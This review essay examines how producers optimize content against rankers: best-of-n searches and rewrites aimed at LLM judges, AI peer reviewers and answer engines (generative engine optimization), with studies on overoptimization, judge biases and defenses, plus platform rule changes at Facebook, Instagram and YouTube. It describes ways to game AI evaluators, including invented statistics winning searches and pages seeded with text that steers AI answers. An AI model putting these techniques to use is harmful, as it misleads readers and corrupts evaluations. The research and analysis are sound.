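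Another option is to protect the audience instead of changing the writer. *Agent Bazaar* (2026) simulates a market in which one seller uses many false identities to post fraudulent listings, and trains AI agents to detect the fraud for buyers. The trained agents still detected most of it when fraudulent listings were in the majority. However, the sellers in these tests did not learn from being detected. A seller trained on the detector's decisions would learn from them as an RLRF agent learns from a ranker's.

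## Experiments in which AI judges and answer engines are the target

A producer who wants to know whether a new headline will rank higher in a search engine usually has to publish it and wait. Many evaluators are now LLM judges, which are LLMs that score or compare content, and anyone can pay to use one. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), one evaluation costs about $0.001 with a cheap model and $0.015 with Claude Sonnet 4, so a producer could have 1,000 drafts judged for about $1 to $15. A judge can also list a draft's weaknesses. The producer can have an AI writer revise the draft using that list, then repeat the process until the score is high enough.

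The method is weaker because the platform may use a different judge from the rented one. Nachimovsky and colleagues found that editing a document with an LLM raises its rank more when the ranker uses the same LLM than when the ranker uses a different one.

### When a higher score stops meaning better content

An AI judge's score is an estimate of what readers would think, and optimizing too hard for the score can lower readers' actual opinion of the work. Researchers call this reward overoptimization, after the learned "reward" scores that developers use to train LLMs. The simplest way to optimize is best-of-n, in which a producer generates n drafts and publishes the highest-scoring one.

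Suppose most of an AI writer's drafts are honest and range in quality from 0 to 9, and the judge scores them correctly. On average, one draft in a hundred contains an impressive invented statistic. The judge gives that draft a 10, although it is worth only 2 to a reader.

| Drafts generated | Average score of the published draft | Its average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 8.4 | 7.6 |
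| 100 | 9.6 | 4.5 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 2.0 |

With ten drafts, the producer usually gets a good, honest one. With a hundred, there is a 63% chance that at least one draft contains an invented statistic, and such a draft always wins. The judge is right about 99 drafts in 100 in every row of the table, but a larger set of drafts is more likely to include one that it misjudges.

Milder errors do less damage. If quality and the judge's errors both follow a bell curve and vary equally, true quality keeps rising with the score, but only half as fast. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, derive this result and then show that real scoring models do worse. Human ratings were too expensive for their experiment, so they treated the score of one large model as the truth. They trained smaller models to imitate it and used these to pick the best of up to 60,000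 answers. True quality first rose and then fell, following the formula

R = d(α − βd), with d² = log n − (n − 1)/n,

where R is the gain in true quality and d measures how hard the search has pushed. The constant α captures the early gains and β the later losses. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, quality peaks at about 150 drafts and has lost a third of its gain by 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using searches of up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results of the longer ones. Scoring models that were larger or had more training data gave better results.

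Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, calculate how the amount of training data limits what anyone can gain from a scoring model. If the model has learned from M comparisons between pairs of answers, the largest true gain grows roughly with √(log M), however long the search. Raising M from 600 to 300,000 increases it by only 40%. The prediction closely fitted their experiments, which searched up to 8,192 answers and used a 70-billion-parameter model as the measure of true quality.

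Both studies locate the peak by measuring true quality, which a producer who sees only the judge's score cannot do. Both also use a model in place of human readers, so the exact curves may differ for people.

### Whether LLM judges prefer LLM-written text

A long search finds whatever the judge overrates, which may include LLM-written prose. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) reanalyzed an experiment by Laurito and colleagues (2025) in which five LLMs chose between a human's and an LLM's description of the same product, research paper or film. The same five models had written the LLM descriptions, so each model judged its own work and that of the other four.

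On average across all these pairings, the judges chose the LLM-written text 78% of the time for products, 61% for papers and 63% for films. Each of the five LLMs chose GPT-4's product descriptions between 77% and 95% of the time, while people chose them only 36% of the time. A seller could therefore get a customer's AI shopping assistant to choose a product by using a description that the customer would like less than the original.

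The judges showed little sign of favoring their own work. They chose it only 1.9 percentage points more often than their general preferences would predict (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6). LLMs seem to share these preferences, so a text rewritten by one model should do well with the others too. *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) similarly found that LLM judges prefer generated summaries to human ones even when a smaller model wrote them. One explanation, which Żatuchin takes from earlier work by Wataoka and colleagues, is that judges give higher scores to predictable wording, whoever wrote it.

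Żatuchin calculates an own-model advantage of 14.8 points from a 2024 experiment by Tan and colleagues, which appears to conflict with these findings. In that experiment, however, the models answered questions using text they had written themselves, and such text repeats claims the model would already make. The advantage that Nachimovsky and colleagues found for matching LLMs may also have a different source, since an editor that shares the ranker's model might be better at predicting which changes will improve a document's ranking.

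The judges were also inconsistent. Where the researchers recorded the order of the texts, the typical judge made about 40% of its decisions purely by position, choosing whichever text came first, or whichever came second, in both orders. Showing every pair in both orders keeps this bias from favoring either side, but it also pulls the results toward 50%, which hides part of any preference.

These judges, which included GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1, are several generations old. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) tests whether scores from recent OpenAI (Sol), Anthropic (Sonnet) and Google (Argon) models change when only the author's name changes. They did, for both human and LLM-written texts, but not always in the same direction. Only 19% of Sonnet's bias was consistent from one text to the next, compared with 57% for Sol and 62% for Argon. A producer could exploit a consistent bias by choosing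 the right name, but an inconsistent one mostly adds noise. Because the study varied names rather than prose, it doesn't show whether the newest judges still prefer LLM-written descriptions as strongly as the older ones did.

Judges also respond to formatting. *Judging the Judges* compared plain prose with the same kind of answer in markdown, a simple notation for headings, bullet points and bold type. Four of the five judges chose markdown almost every time, between 17 and 40 percentage points more often than people did. The human comparison covers only 30 pairs, so the exact gaps are uncertain. In benchmarks where an LLM judge decides which of two AI systems gave the better answer, a developer could improve a system's ranking by training it to use more bullet points, though people who read the answers might notice no improvement.

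### Rewriting papers for AI reviewers

Scientific peer review gives authors a strong reason to optimize for LLM judges. A detector classified 21% of the 75,800 reviews at ICLR 2026, a major AI conference, as AI-generated. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) had an LLM rewrite 60 of the submitted papers, giving it an AI review of each one. A single rewrite raised the AI reviewers' scores by an average of 0.45 points and made the papers 6.5% more similar to one another, much as imitation made students' texts more alike in the ranking contests.

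Baumann and colleagues call this "paper laundering" and describe the changes as cosmetic. Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026), in *Review Arcade*, object that the instructions did not rule out deeper changes. In their own test, an LLM reviewed and edited each of 984 papers ten times. One set of instructions allowed only superficial edits, another neither forbade nor encouraged deeper ones, and a third encouraged the LLM to do anything that might get the paper accepted, including inventing results. The method worked only in some settings, where it raised the overall scores of 36% of the papers. That rate is modest, given that the same model wrote both the reviews and the edits, which should have made it easier to raise the scores.

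Other researchers have limited the edits more strictly. *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (2026) uses the AI reviewer's feedback to improve a paper's presentation while keeping the scientific content fixed, and reports that current AI reviewers systematically reward such changes. The method in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (2026) repeatedly rewrites only the abstract to raise the reviewer's rating. Its test set of 100 papers includes work from medicine and the journal *Nature Communications*, so the concern extends beyond AI conferences.

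Some of these gains may be improvement rather than gaming, since a clearer paper is better for human readers too. The scores alone can't show which, because they track human judgment poorly. Hatzel and colleagues compared AI and human scores on a scale from 1 to 5. With its best instructions, GPT-5.4 missed the average human score by 0.69 points, while giving every paper a 2.5 would have missed by 0.68. *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026) accordingly warns against reading a higher score as a sign of scientific merit.

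Human reviewers are unreliable as well. In an experiment at the NeurIPS conference, a second committee rejected about half of the papers that the first had accepted. But their errors are harder to exploit, because an author can't test 1,000 drafts on the people who will review the paper. In the study by Baumann and colleagues, AI reviewers' scores had a correlation of 0.49 with each other and only 0.15 with human scores, which suggests that a paper tuned to one AI reviewer will often score well with another.

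### Measuring visibility in an AI answer

Answer engines don't give pages a score that producers can see, so researchers of generative engine optimization (GEO), the practice of changing content so that answer engines cite or recommend it, have to construct one. The most common measure is position-adjusted word count. It credits a source with the words in each sentence that cites it, splits the credit if the sentence cites several sources, and gives more weight to earlier sentences. For source j in an answer of N sentences, it is

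Σᵢ (cᵢⱼ/cᵢ) · Lᵢ · exp(−i/(N − 1)),

where Lᵢ is the number of words in sentence i, cᵢ is the number of citations in it, and cᵢⱼ is the number of those that go to j. Researchers then convert the results into shares that add up to 100%.

Suppose an answer has three sentences of 20 words each. The first cites page A, the second cites both A and B, and the third cites B. Each page accounts for 30 words, but A's share of visibility is 66% because earlier words get more weight. This weighting is based on a guess that readers pay more attention to the start of an answer.

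Aggarwal and colleagues introduced this measure and the term GEO in a paper whose final version appeared in 2024. According to *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026), a survey of 45 studies, Aggarwal's team gave GPT-3.5 the top five Google results for a question, edited one of them, and compared the answers. Adding quotations raised the edited page's share from 19.3% to 27.2%, a relative increase of about 41%. The common marketing claim that GEO raises visibility by "up to 40%" comes from this result.

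In *Beyond the Vacuum*, Sourirajan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on the same benchmark with two newer models as answer engines. The table shows the edited page's share of visibility, in percent.

| Edit | GPT-3.5 (2024) | gpt-oss-120b (2026) | Llama 3.3 70B (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.3 | 20.0 | 20.2 |
| Add quotations | 27.2 | 22.0 | 22.6 |
| Add statistics | 25.2 | 23.1 | 22.4 |
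| Cite sources | 24.6 | 21.7 | 21.4 |
| Improve fluency | 24.7 | 21.9 | 21.4 |
| Repeat keywords | 17.7 | 20.5 | 21.7 |
| Shorten the text | not tested | 23.4 | 21.1 |
| List pros and cons | not tested | 20.7 | 22.5 |

Most edits still help, but the gains are about a third of what they were or less for quotations, and they vary by engine. Shortening the page was the best single edit for one model but one of the weaker edits for the other.

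Results depend even more on the choice of measure. *C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) measured how early an answer cites a page, using more than 1,900 queries about products, news, debates and other subjects. Of 54 combinations of edit and subject, only three produced a statistically significant gain, all in product recommendations. With Claude 3.5 Haiku as the answer engine, no edit worked. The different measures explain much of the conflict with the earlier results, since an answer can devote more words to a page without citing it sooner.

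Puerto and colleagues also changed where pages appeared in the list that the model reads. For retail products, putting a page first in that list moved its citation up by 2.77 places on average, while the most effective edit moved it up by 0.36. A page's ordinary search rank therefore still matters even when nobody looks at the search results.

### When an edit makes a page harder to find

All these tests gave the model the edited page. A live engine must first search the web and retrieve the page. Martinez writes the chance of a citation as the product of three probabilities: that the engine searches, that it retrieves the page, and that it cites a page it has retrieved. Suppose an engine searches for half of all questions, retrieves a page in 10% of those searches, and cites the page 20% of the times it retrieves it. The page is then cited in 1% of answers. If an edit raises the citation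 rate for retrieved pages to 25% but lowers the retrieval rate to 7%, the page is cited in only 0.88% of answers, although the edit would have counted as a success in a test that supplied the page directly.

SAGEO Arena, a test Martinez describes, found this kind of loss when it made pages compete with 171,003 documents for a place in the answer. Optimizing the main text reduced a page's presence in the top 20 search results by about 9% and its final citations by 6%. *Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that most academic studies skip the retrieval stage, while companies that sell GEO services work on both stages and measure results on live engines.

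### Why gains shrink when competitors make the same edits

An edit that raises a page's visibility may stop helping once other pages adopt it, because shares of visibility always add up to 100%. Suppose five equally good pages have 20% each, and an edit makes a page 1.5 times as attractive to the answer engine. The first page to use it gets 27%. When three pages use it, each of the three gets 23%, and when all five do, they are back at 20%. Each page still has a reason to keep the edit, because if it alone undid the edit, its share would fall to 14%.

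Puerto and colleagues observed this decline when they let between one and ten competing pages use the same edit. Early adopters gained the most, and the average gain shrank toward zero as more pages used it. When a model ranks all ten pages, the average gain must reach zero once they all use the edit, because one page can only move up if another moves down.

Sourirajan and colleagues trained a small LLM to read a question and all the competing pages, then select a combination of edits from 15 options. To build the training data, they tried up to 50 combinations on each page and recorded the resulting visibility, so the approach resembles training on a ranker's feedback.

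The trained model raised a page's share from 20.0% to 32.6% with gpt-oss-120b as the answer engine. That share fell by only 11% as the proportion of rewritten pages rose from 0% to 80%, apparently because the model switched to edits that rivals had not used. Pages with a single standard edit did much worse, and at 80% adoption they were less visible than an unedited page is when nobody optimizes.

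The rivals in this test were easy to beat, however. They used random combinations of edits, added quotations, or followed the rules of an older system, and none had the trained model. If all five publishers used the model, they could not each have 32.6% of the answer, and the advantage would probably disappear, as it did for the simpler edits.

### Edits that inform readers and edits that only affect the model

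As in other contests for rank, users benefit only if the edits add something useful, such as a shop's current prices, rather than just a more confident tone. Martinez describes an experiment with 252,000 trials on six LLMs, in which a page's relevance to the question and its position in the list had the greatest effect on which source the model cited first. Explicit prices and recent dates also helped, while formatting alone had little effect. These results are encouraging because relevance, prices and dates are also useful to readers.

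But an LLM can't always distinguish true additions from false ones. Another study in the survey found that when sources conflicted, models relied on how directly a page addressed the question, often more than on signs of credibility such as scientific references. A page with a clear, direct but wrong answer could therefore do well. Similarly, gaming the ranking with invented quotations or statistics may raise a page's visibility as much as improving the page with real ones.

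In tests of the system by Sourirajan and colleagues, an LLM judge rated the faithfulness of the results to the original pages at 8.3 without edits and 4.9 with the trained model's edits. Its rating for citation accuracy fell from 6.2 to 4.2. The instructions had forbidden invented quotations, sources and numbers. Some of the new material may be true, because anything not in the original lowers the ratings even if it is accurate. But a publisher using such a system responsibly would have to check every addition.

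Martinez proposes judging an edit by whether the facts remain true, the evidence is genuine, the text informs people instead of instructing the model, and the page discloses its commercial purpose. The text that some producers plant in their pages purely to steer AI answers fails this standard even when it works.

### Defenses and their costs

An engine can make a judge harder to exploit by adding a second one. In the best-of-n example, suppose two judges make mistakes independently and each draft gets the lower of their scores. An invented statistic then fools both judges in only one draft in 10,000. With 100 drafts, the true quality of the published one rises from 4.5 with one judge to 8.8 with two. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reports that combining scoring models reduces the problem. The benefit is smaller when the judges share preferences, as LLMs seem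 to, because a draft that fools one will often fool the other. Each extra judge also makes every evaluation more expensive.

Another approach is to remove the features that judges overrate. Żatuchin cites a study in which rewriting both answers in the same style reduced judges' preference for their own work by a third to a half. An answer engine could rewrite web pages in the same style before comparing them, but this might introduce errors or remove useful formatting, such as a table of prices that is easier to use than a paragraph containing the same numbers.

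Engines can also filter out manipulated pages. Martinez reports that one method that compares the retrieved documents with each other cut the success of some attacks by up to 80% with little loss of accuracy. Filters that look for suspicious words or unnatural phrasing miss some fluent rewrites and can also remove good pages. If 50 of 1,000 pages contain manipulation, a filter that catches 80% of those but wrongly removes 5% of the rest will remove 40 manipulated pages and about 48 honest ones. If the honest ones come mainly from small firms describing their own products, answers will lean further toward well-known companies.

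A ban on promotional content carries a similar risk. CUHK Business School's *Can you truly trust AI recommendations?* describes a game-theory model by Liao, Ke and Xu in which firms can publish favorable articles and forum posts to get an AI to recommend their products. In the model, banning such content protects consumers if the worst products are very poor, but it can do harm if they are only mediocre, because good products with few reviews lose a way to be discovered. The result depends on consumers checking recommended products themselves before buying, which some people don't do.

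Wen and colleagues propose disclosure and outside audits so that users would know when commercial content had materially influenced an answer. A label would let the engine keep using helpful promotional pages. But the engine would have to identify which forum posts and product comparisons a company had paid for, and companies have good reason not to disclose those payments.

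## What publishers and video creators did when platforms changed their rules

When a platform changes how it ranks or pays for content, publishers and creators have to decide whether to adapt, with their income at stake. Researchers can then study professional work instead of contest entries. But platforms usually change the rules for everyone at once, so researchers have to estimate what producers would have done without the change.

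### How difference-in-differences can go wrong

Most of the evidence comes from difference-in-differences, a method that subtracts the change in a less affected group from the change in a more affected one. Suppose a feed begins to reward comments on political posts. Before the new rule, a newspaper ends 10% of its political posts and 5% of its sports posts with a question. Afterwards, the shares are 18% and 7%. The political share rose by 8 percentage points and the sports share by 2, so the estimated effect is 6 points.

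If the political desk was already gaining 3 points on the sports desk over periods of this length, half of the 6-point estimate comes from that older trend. Researchers can check earlier data for such trends, but they can't use it to detect a coincidence, such as an election campaign that began the same week and could also explain why political posts asked more questions. The estimate can also be too low. If the sports desk copied the trick from its colleagues, its 2-point rise is also an effect of the change, and the true effect on political posts is 8 points.

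### Newspaper headlines after Facebook demoted politics

On July 19, 2022, Facebook announced that it had changed its feed to show people less political content. Shen (2025), in *Platforms as Editors*, used this event to study US newspapers, which often write one headline for print and another for the web and Facebook. Shen matched the print and online headlines for articles from eleven major papers. The print headline shows how editors presented the same story without Facebook in mind.

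A program scored each headline's slant by counting phrases used more by congressional Democrats as negative and those used more by congressional Republicans as positive. In Shen's example, the *New York Times* printed the headline "Republicans' Four-Step Plan for Dismantling the Care Act", which scores 0. On Facebook it became "Republicans' 4-Step Plan to Repeal the Affordable Care Act", which scores −7.17 because it contains the law's full name. Few readers would call the second headline more partisan, so the score can change because of wording that has little to do with bias.

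Shen then measured the gap between each Facebook post and its print headline. Stories with strongly slanted print headlines are the more affected group because they are more likely to be political. Each unit of print slant added 0.714 to the gap in the three weeks before the announcement, and 0.304 less than that in the three weeks after. The drop was similar over two weeks (0.284) and smaller over four (0.206). The gap in emotional tone and the number of posts per day did not change. Average views per post fell from about 100,000 to 73,000, while comments and shares per view stayed the same, which suggests that Facebook was showing the posts to fewer people, not that readers had lost interest.

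Shen concludes that newspapers moderated their posts, but posts can move closer to print without becoming less slanted. The table applies Shen's estimates to a story with a print slant of 5 in either direction and compares it with a story whose print headline is neutral.

| | Before the announcement | After |
|---|---|---|
| Extra gap between post and print headline | 3.6 | 2.1 |
| Extra slant of the post | 1.7 | 3.1 |

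Newspapers had been dropping partisan phrases when they wrote Facebook posts for these stories. They now kept more of those phrases, which made the posts more slanted. This is compatible with another of Shen's suggestions, that editors put less work into rewriting headlines for an audience that had shrunk.

Most of the headlines that prompted the worry about algorithms, those with partisan phrases only in the online version, are in Shen's comparison group. Among all the matched headlines that differed in wording, 22,562 had partisan phrases only online and 6,575 only in print. The story about the Affordable Care Act is one of the 22,562. It is plainly political, but the method treats it as unaffected because its print slant is 0. The estimate therefore can't show whether newspapers stopped adding partisan phrases to neutral headlines.

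The result may also depend on few stories. Only about 5% of those matched pairs had any slant in print. If the same was true of the 3,202 posts around the announcement, the result depends on about 165 of them. It could also be a coincidence, because Senate Democrats unveiled the Inflation Reduction Act eight days after Facebook's announcement. Editors were likely to use the bill's name in both versions of a headline, which would narrow the gap even if they had not heard of Facebook's change. Shen found no effect around randomly chosen dates, but that does not rule out the effect of an unusual event that month.

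### What Shen's model adds

The event study covers a few weeks and can't say how much of the slant in online news comes from Facebook. To estimate that, Shen built a separate model of users, the algorithm and newspapers. A user's interest W in commenting on or sharing a post includes the terms

α(s − λ)² − β(s − μ)²,

where s is the post's slant, λ is the slant people expect from that newspaper, and μ is the user's own position. Users thus like posts that surprise them and posts that agree with them. The algorithm puts its own weights on the same two terms and adds ζ · log(1 + exp(W)), which rewards posts that users are likely to engage with. Newspapers choose whether to push each headline to the left or right of the print version. Shen's estimates suggest that they do so to gain views, and that they care little about comments and shares.

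Shen then simulated what newspapers would do under other algorithms.

| Change to the algorithm | Reduction in added slant |
|---|---|
| Gives no weight of its own to slant, but still rewards engagement | 90% |
| Keeps its own weight on slant, but stops rewarding engagement | 16% |
| Does neither | 100% |

The claim that algorithms cause about 90% of the extra slant online comes from the first row. The percentages apply only to slant that could be removed in the model, which treats the rest as random variation. If headlines had 10 units of added slant and 6 were random variation, a 90% reduction would remove 3.6 of the other 4.

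The result also follows largely from the model's assumptions about newspapers. In the model, newspapers gain only from views and engagement on Facebook, and the algorithm alone determines the views, so under a neutral algorithm they have almost no reason to change a headline. Real web headlines also have to attract people from search engines, and newspapers employ editors for that purpose. An editor who expected readers to search for "Affordable Care Act" would have put the full name in the headline even if Facebook did not exist. Under the model, that choice would be counted as an effect of Facebook's algorithm.

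Shen's claim that Facebook roughly tripled the effect of users' own preferences is also flawed because it treats ζ, which is about 2.2, as if it multiplied those preferences directly. But log(1 + exp(W)) rises with W only in proportion to the chance that a viewer comments or shares, which was about 0.3%, so this part of the formula adds less than 1% to the effect of users' preferences. The algorithm's own weight on slant remains, at about 0.8 times the users' weight. That is still an incentive to add slant, but a much weaker one than the tripling implies. The event study does not depend on this calculation and remains the better evidence that newspapers respond to Facebook at all.

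### Less attention, but about as many posts

Facebook's demotion of politics and news lasted for years, so producers had time to adjust how much they posted. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (Talaga, Wertz and colleagues, 2025) covers 5.2 million posts by 40 US news organizations from 2016 to early 2025, which drew 7.9 billion reactions. Reactions fell by about 78% between 2021 and 2024, but the organizations did not post less. From week to week, the number of posts was almost unrelated to the number of reactions per post.

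The timing suggests that Facebook's policy caused the decline in reactions. The average post's reactions fell from 1,793 to 1,185 after Facebook extended the demotion to more users in spring 2022. They fell again, from 845 to 520, around the time of further restrictions in 2023. When Facebook's owner, Meta, ended the policy in January 2025, the average rose from 633 to 1,193. Donald Trump returned to office in the same month, which may explain part of the recovery, but it can't explain the earlier losses.

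Talaga and colleagues used 21 pages unrelated to news, such as those of Walmart and the National Football League, as a comparison group. Reactions to these pages rose to 1.78 times their earlier level, while reactions to news fell to 0.22 times theirs. Relative to the comparison group, news therefore lost 88% of its reactions (0.22 / 1.78 ≈ 0.12). This probably overstates the loss, because Facebook fills the place of a removed news story with another post, and some of the attention that news lost may have gone to the comparison pages.

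Shen's data on newspapers, broadcasters and political influencers can be used to check views and subject matter. The table shows monthly averages calculated from the totals for two periods.

| Per month | April 2017 to April 2022 | May 2022 to December 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| News posts | 16,300 | 15,200 | −7% |
| Other posts, such as sports | 9,300 | 11,300 | +21% |
| Views of news posts | 3.6 billion | 0.84 billion | −76% |
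| Views of other posts | 2.3 billion | 1.6 billion | −29% |

These producers lost three-quarters of the audience for their news posts but published only 7% fewer of them. They also posted more about other subjects, as one would expect if they were following the audience. But the earlier period included the height of the pandemic and the 2020 election, so some of the shift away from news would probably have happened anyway.

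A newspaper has little reason to post less on Facebook, because it writes its articles for its own site anyway and can post a link in a minute, which is worth doing even for a small audience. The number of posts is therefore a poor measure of how much a ranking change matters to newspapers. A response is more likely to show up in easy changes, such as rewording a headline, or in expensive decisions, such as hiring a video team.

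### Instagram's push for video

In 2022, Instagram gave publishers a reason to invest in video. On May 3, it announced a test that would give videos more prominence, and at the end of June it began turning almost all videos into Reels, its short-video format. Many users protested that they wanted to see their friends' photographs, and in late July Instagram promised to reconsider. For *The impact of recommender system changes on production and consumption of news*, Bauer and Soulié (2025) collected 23,283 posts by 20 French newspapers and magazines from February 2022 to April 2023.

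They report that engagement with videos rose by 45% relative to pictures, though their estimate of 0.45 on a logarithmic scale strictly means 57%. Part of this gain reflects a loss for pictures, because Instagram can show more videos only by showing less of something else. That doesn't matter for measuring a platform's total effect on the balance between formats, but it means the figure overstates how much a publisher's videos gained in absolute terms.

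Publishers responded much less than users. The share of their posts with video rose by 5 percentage points, from a little over 20%, and most of that increase came after August. The response may have been small because pictures still got more likes and comments than videos and were cheaper to make. A video got about 47% as much engagement as a comparable picture post before the announcement and about 74% afterwards.

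The average conceals very different decisions.

| Share of posts with video | February to April 2022 | May to August 2022 | After August 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven outlets that made few videos throughout | 9% | 9% | 7% |
| Five outlets that made many throughout | 50% | 53% | 49% |
| Eight outlets that increased their share | 18% | 20% | 34% |
| All outlets | 23% | 25% | 31% |

The eight outlets in the third row, which include *Le Monde* and *Elle*, almost doubled their share of video, while the other twelve hardly changed. Bauer and Soulié sorted the outlets by what they ended up doing, so the table shows how the outlets responded but not why. The share of the group's total engagement held by outlets that stayed with pictures fell from 40% to 20%, although other differences between the magazines may have contributed.

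The delay is harder to interpret. According to the weekly estimates, the extra engagement for video was largest in July and had faded by November, but publishers did not start making more videos until September. They may have needed several months to notice the reward, hire people and buy equipment, by which time much of the reward had gone. Or they may have been responding to something else, such as the growth of TikTok. Every outlet faced the same change, so the production figures only compare output before and after it, with no unaffected group for comparison. Data on what the same outlets posted on other platforms, such as Facebook, would help to separate the two explanations.

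Publishers also made videos with higher resolution and a narrower range of lengths, as one would expect if they were fitting them to the Reels format. Neither change shows whether the journalism improved.

### When Facebook demoted engagement bait

On December 18, 2017, Facebook began to demote engagement bait, meaning posts that try to rank higher in the feed by asking people to vote, like or share. *Algorithms and Online News* (Chiou and Tucker, 2025) compared visits to 136 news sites from Facebook with visits to the same sites from Twitter, which made no such change at the time.

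Visits from Facebook fell by 14% relative to visits from Twitter. (A passage that puts the fall at 24% contains an arithmetic error.) The evidence for this average is weak. The estimate is significant only at the 10% level, and when Chiou and Tucker ran the same comparison on October and November, before anything had changed, they found a fall of about 20%. That earlier fall was not significant either, but it was larger than the estimated effect, so the check does little to rule out an earlier trend.

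The most recently founded quarter of the sites lost about 37% of their visits from Facebook relative to those from Twitter, while the older ones had no clear loss. New sites have fewer loyal readers and may have relied more on bait, which would make them the sites the rule change was meant to affect. Sites with a high score for search engine optimization were back at their earlier level in January, while the others showed no sign of recovery.

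Chiou and Tucker suggest that skilled publishers might have recovered either by improving their posts so that people wanted to discuss them, or by gaming the ranking with a form of bait that Facebook's program missed. They can't tell which happened, because they counted visits and did not examine the posts. They also found that people logged off from Facebook less often, relative to Twitter, after the demotion. This suggests a better experience for users, but the comparison uses only twelve monthly figures.

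### Whether Facebook's 2018 change made posts angrier

A few weeks later, on January 11, 2018, Facebook announced a change that attracted far more attention. Posts from friends and family would take priority over those from publishers and businesses. Facebook also said that publishers would lose less if their posts prompted conversations between friends. Critics have since argued that this rewarded anger, because people comment on things that make them angry.

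The most direct evidence about producers' motives comes from internal documents that former Facebook employee Frances Haugen made public in 2021. In them, Facebook staff warned that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage to get more reactions. European parties had complained that the platform was pushing them to post angrier messages and that they would be at a disadvantage if they refused. The documents also showed that the ranking algorithm had counted an angry reaction as five likes. People who run a party's page know why they changed their posts, while outside researchers can only infer this. But parties also have an interest in blaming Facebook for their own attacks on opponents, and their complaints do not show how much their posts changed.

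Political parties' Facebook posts became more negative. Coders classified 14,293 posts by parties in 12 European countries, all from the last two weeks before the 2014 and 2019 European Parliament elections.

| Share of parties' posts | 2014 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals to fear or anger | 4.7% | 8% |
| Attacks on opponents | 5% | 7% |
| Dramatization | 4.7% | 6% |
| Populist content | 4% | 6% |

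If Facebook's 2018 change led parties to post differently, the kinds of post they used more should also have earned more engagement than before. Attacks on opponents fit this pattern, with no clear advantage in 2014 but more shares and comments in 2019. However, appeals to fear or anger got roughly 75% to 80% more shares in both years, so their advantage existed well before the change. Parties also used more populist content, even though it got more engagement in 2014 and had no clear advantage in 2019. They may have been slow to notice, or they may have used it for reasons unrelated to the ranking algorithm.

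Much else happened in the five years between the two elections, including the arrival of over a million refugees in 2015 and the British vote to leave the European Union. Conservative parties changed most, while nationalist parties were already using these tactics in 2014. Data from only two elections can't show whether the change began before or after January 2018. A comparison with the parties' leaflets or press releases from the same weeks would show whether the parties became angrier everywhere or only on Facebook.

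Bailo, Meese and Hurcombe (2021), in *The institutional impacts of algorithmic distribution*, examined about two million posts by 32 Australian news outlets from 2014 to 2020. Reactions to the posts peaked in 2015 and had been declining since 2016, with no sudden fall when Facebook changed its ranking in 2018. Outlets that had built their audience on social media, such as BuzzFeed Australia, lost the most. Facebook's share of their traffic fell from almost 40% to 20% around the time of the change.

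The outlets responded in different ways. The *Herald Sun* posted less in 2018 and more in 2019, the women's site Mamamia eventually cut back sharply, and *The Guardian* carried on much as before. Most outlets had never depended on Facebook, and all the groups got a somewhat larger share of their traffic from Google afterwards.

Bailo and colleagues expected outlets to seek more comments, since Facebook had said it would favor conversation. By May 2019, comments per post had risen to 1.56 times their early 2017 level. But Facebook may have shown people the posts that were already attracting comments, and Australia held a federal election that month. Most of the growth came from the two public broadcasters, whose content Facebook may have favored because Australians trust them. Bailo and colleagues say their data do not support causal conclusions, and they did not measure whether the posts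 became angrier.

A few publishers closed. LittleThings, a site that published feel-good stories for women, shut down at the end of February 2018. Gruen and Townes report in *Facebook Friends?* that its chief executive said its unpaid traffic from Facebook had fallen by 75%. A loss of that size within weeks is good evidence that the change hurt LittleThings, which had depended heavily on Facebook, but we can infer little from it about publishers in general, because the company became known because it failed. The online magazine *Slate* also reported a severe loss, but its Facebook traffic had been falling since January 2017, a year before the change.

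Gruen and Townes collected data from eight nonprofit news organizations without selecting them by outcome. In the three months after the change, visits from Facebook fell by about 30% at three of them and by about 10% at two, and rose at the other three, by about 50% in one case. Chiou and Tucker found no measurable effect on visits to the 136 sites in their sample. They estimate a loss of 4%, but their data are compatible with anything from a 19% loss to a 14% gain and cover only February and March. The average publisher may therefore have lost a moderate amount of traffic, though not most of it.

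These findings are much stronger evidence that the change damaged some publishers than that it made content angrier. The internal documents provide a motive for angrier content, and the party posts show a trend in that direction, but no study here compares the tone of producers who were more exposed to the change with the tone of those who were less exposed.

### When YouTube changed who earns money

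Changes in how creators are paid have affected content more clearly. In September 2019, YouTube settled US Federal Trade Commission charges that it had collected data from children without their parents' consent. From January 2020, it removed personalized advertising from videos made for children, along with personalized recommendations, comments and several other features. Creators who had turned off personalized advertising reported that their ad prices fell by 60% to 90%.

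In *COPPAcalypse?* (2024), Johnson, Lin and colleagues followed 5,066 popular US channels from July 2018 to December 2020 and compared children's channels with general-audience channels. The table gives the estimated effects on channels that had made only children's videos.

| Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|
| New videos | −18% |
| Share of content that was original | −11% |
| Share of videos with captions written by hand | −27% |
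| User ratings | −10% |
| Views | −20% |

The decline in new videos understates the loss of original content, because more of the remaining videos reused old material. If a channel makes 18% fewer videos and the original share of each falls by 11%, its output of original content falls by 27% (0.82 × 0.89 = 0.73). Channels that had made both children's videos and other videos cut the children's share by more than a third, while channels devoted to children changed their mix only slightly. Smaller channels reduced their output the most.

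Because YouTube removed personalized ads and personalized recommendations on the same day, Johnson and colleagues can't tell how much of the effect was due to lost income and how much to lost exposure. Creators said advertising mattered most. The pandemic also began a few weeks after the change, and lockdowns may have affected children's channels differently from others. If creators who gave up on children's videos competed with the comparison channels, the estimate could be too high or too low, depending on how those channels reacted.

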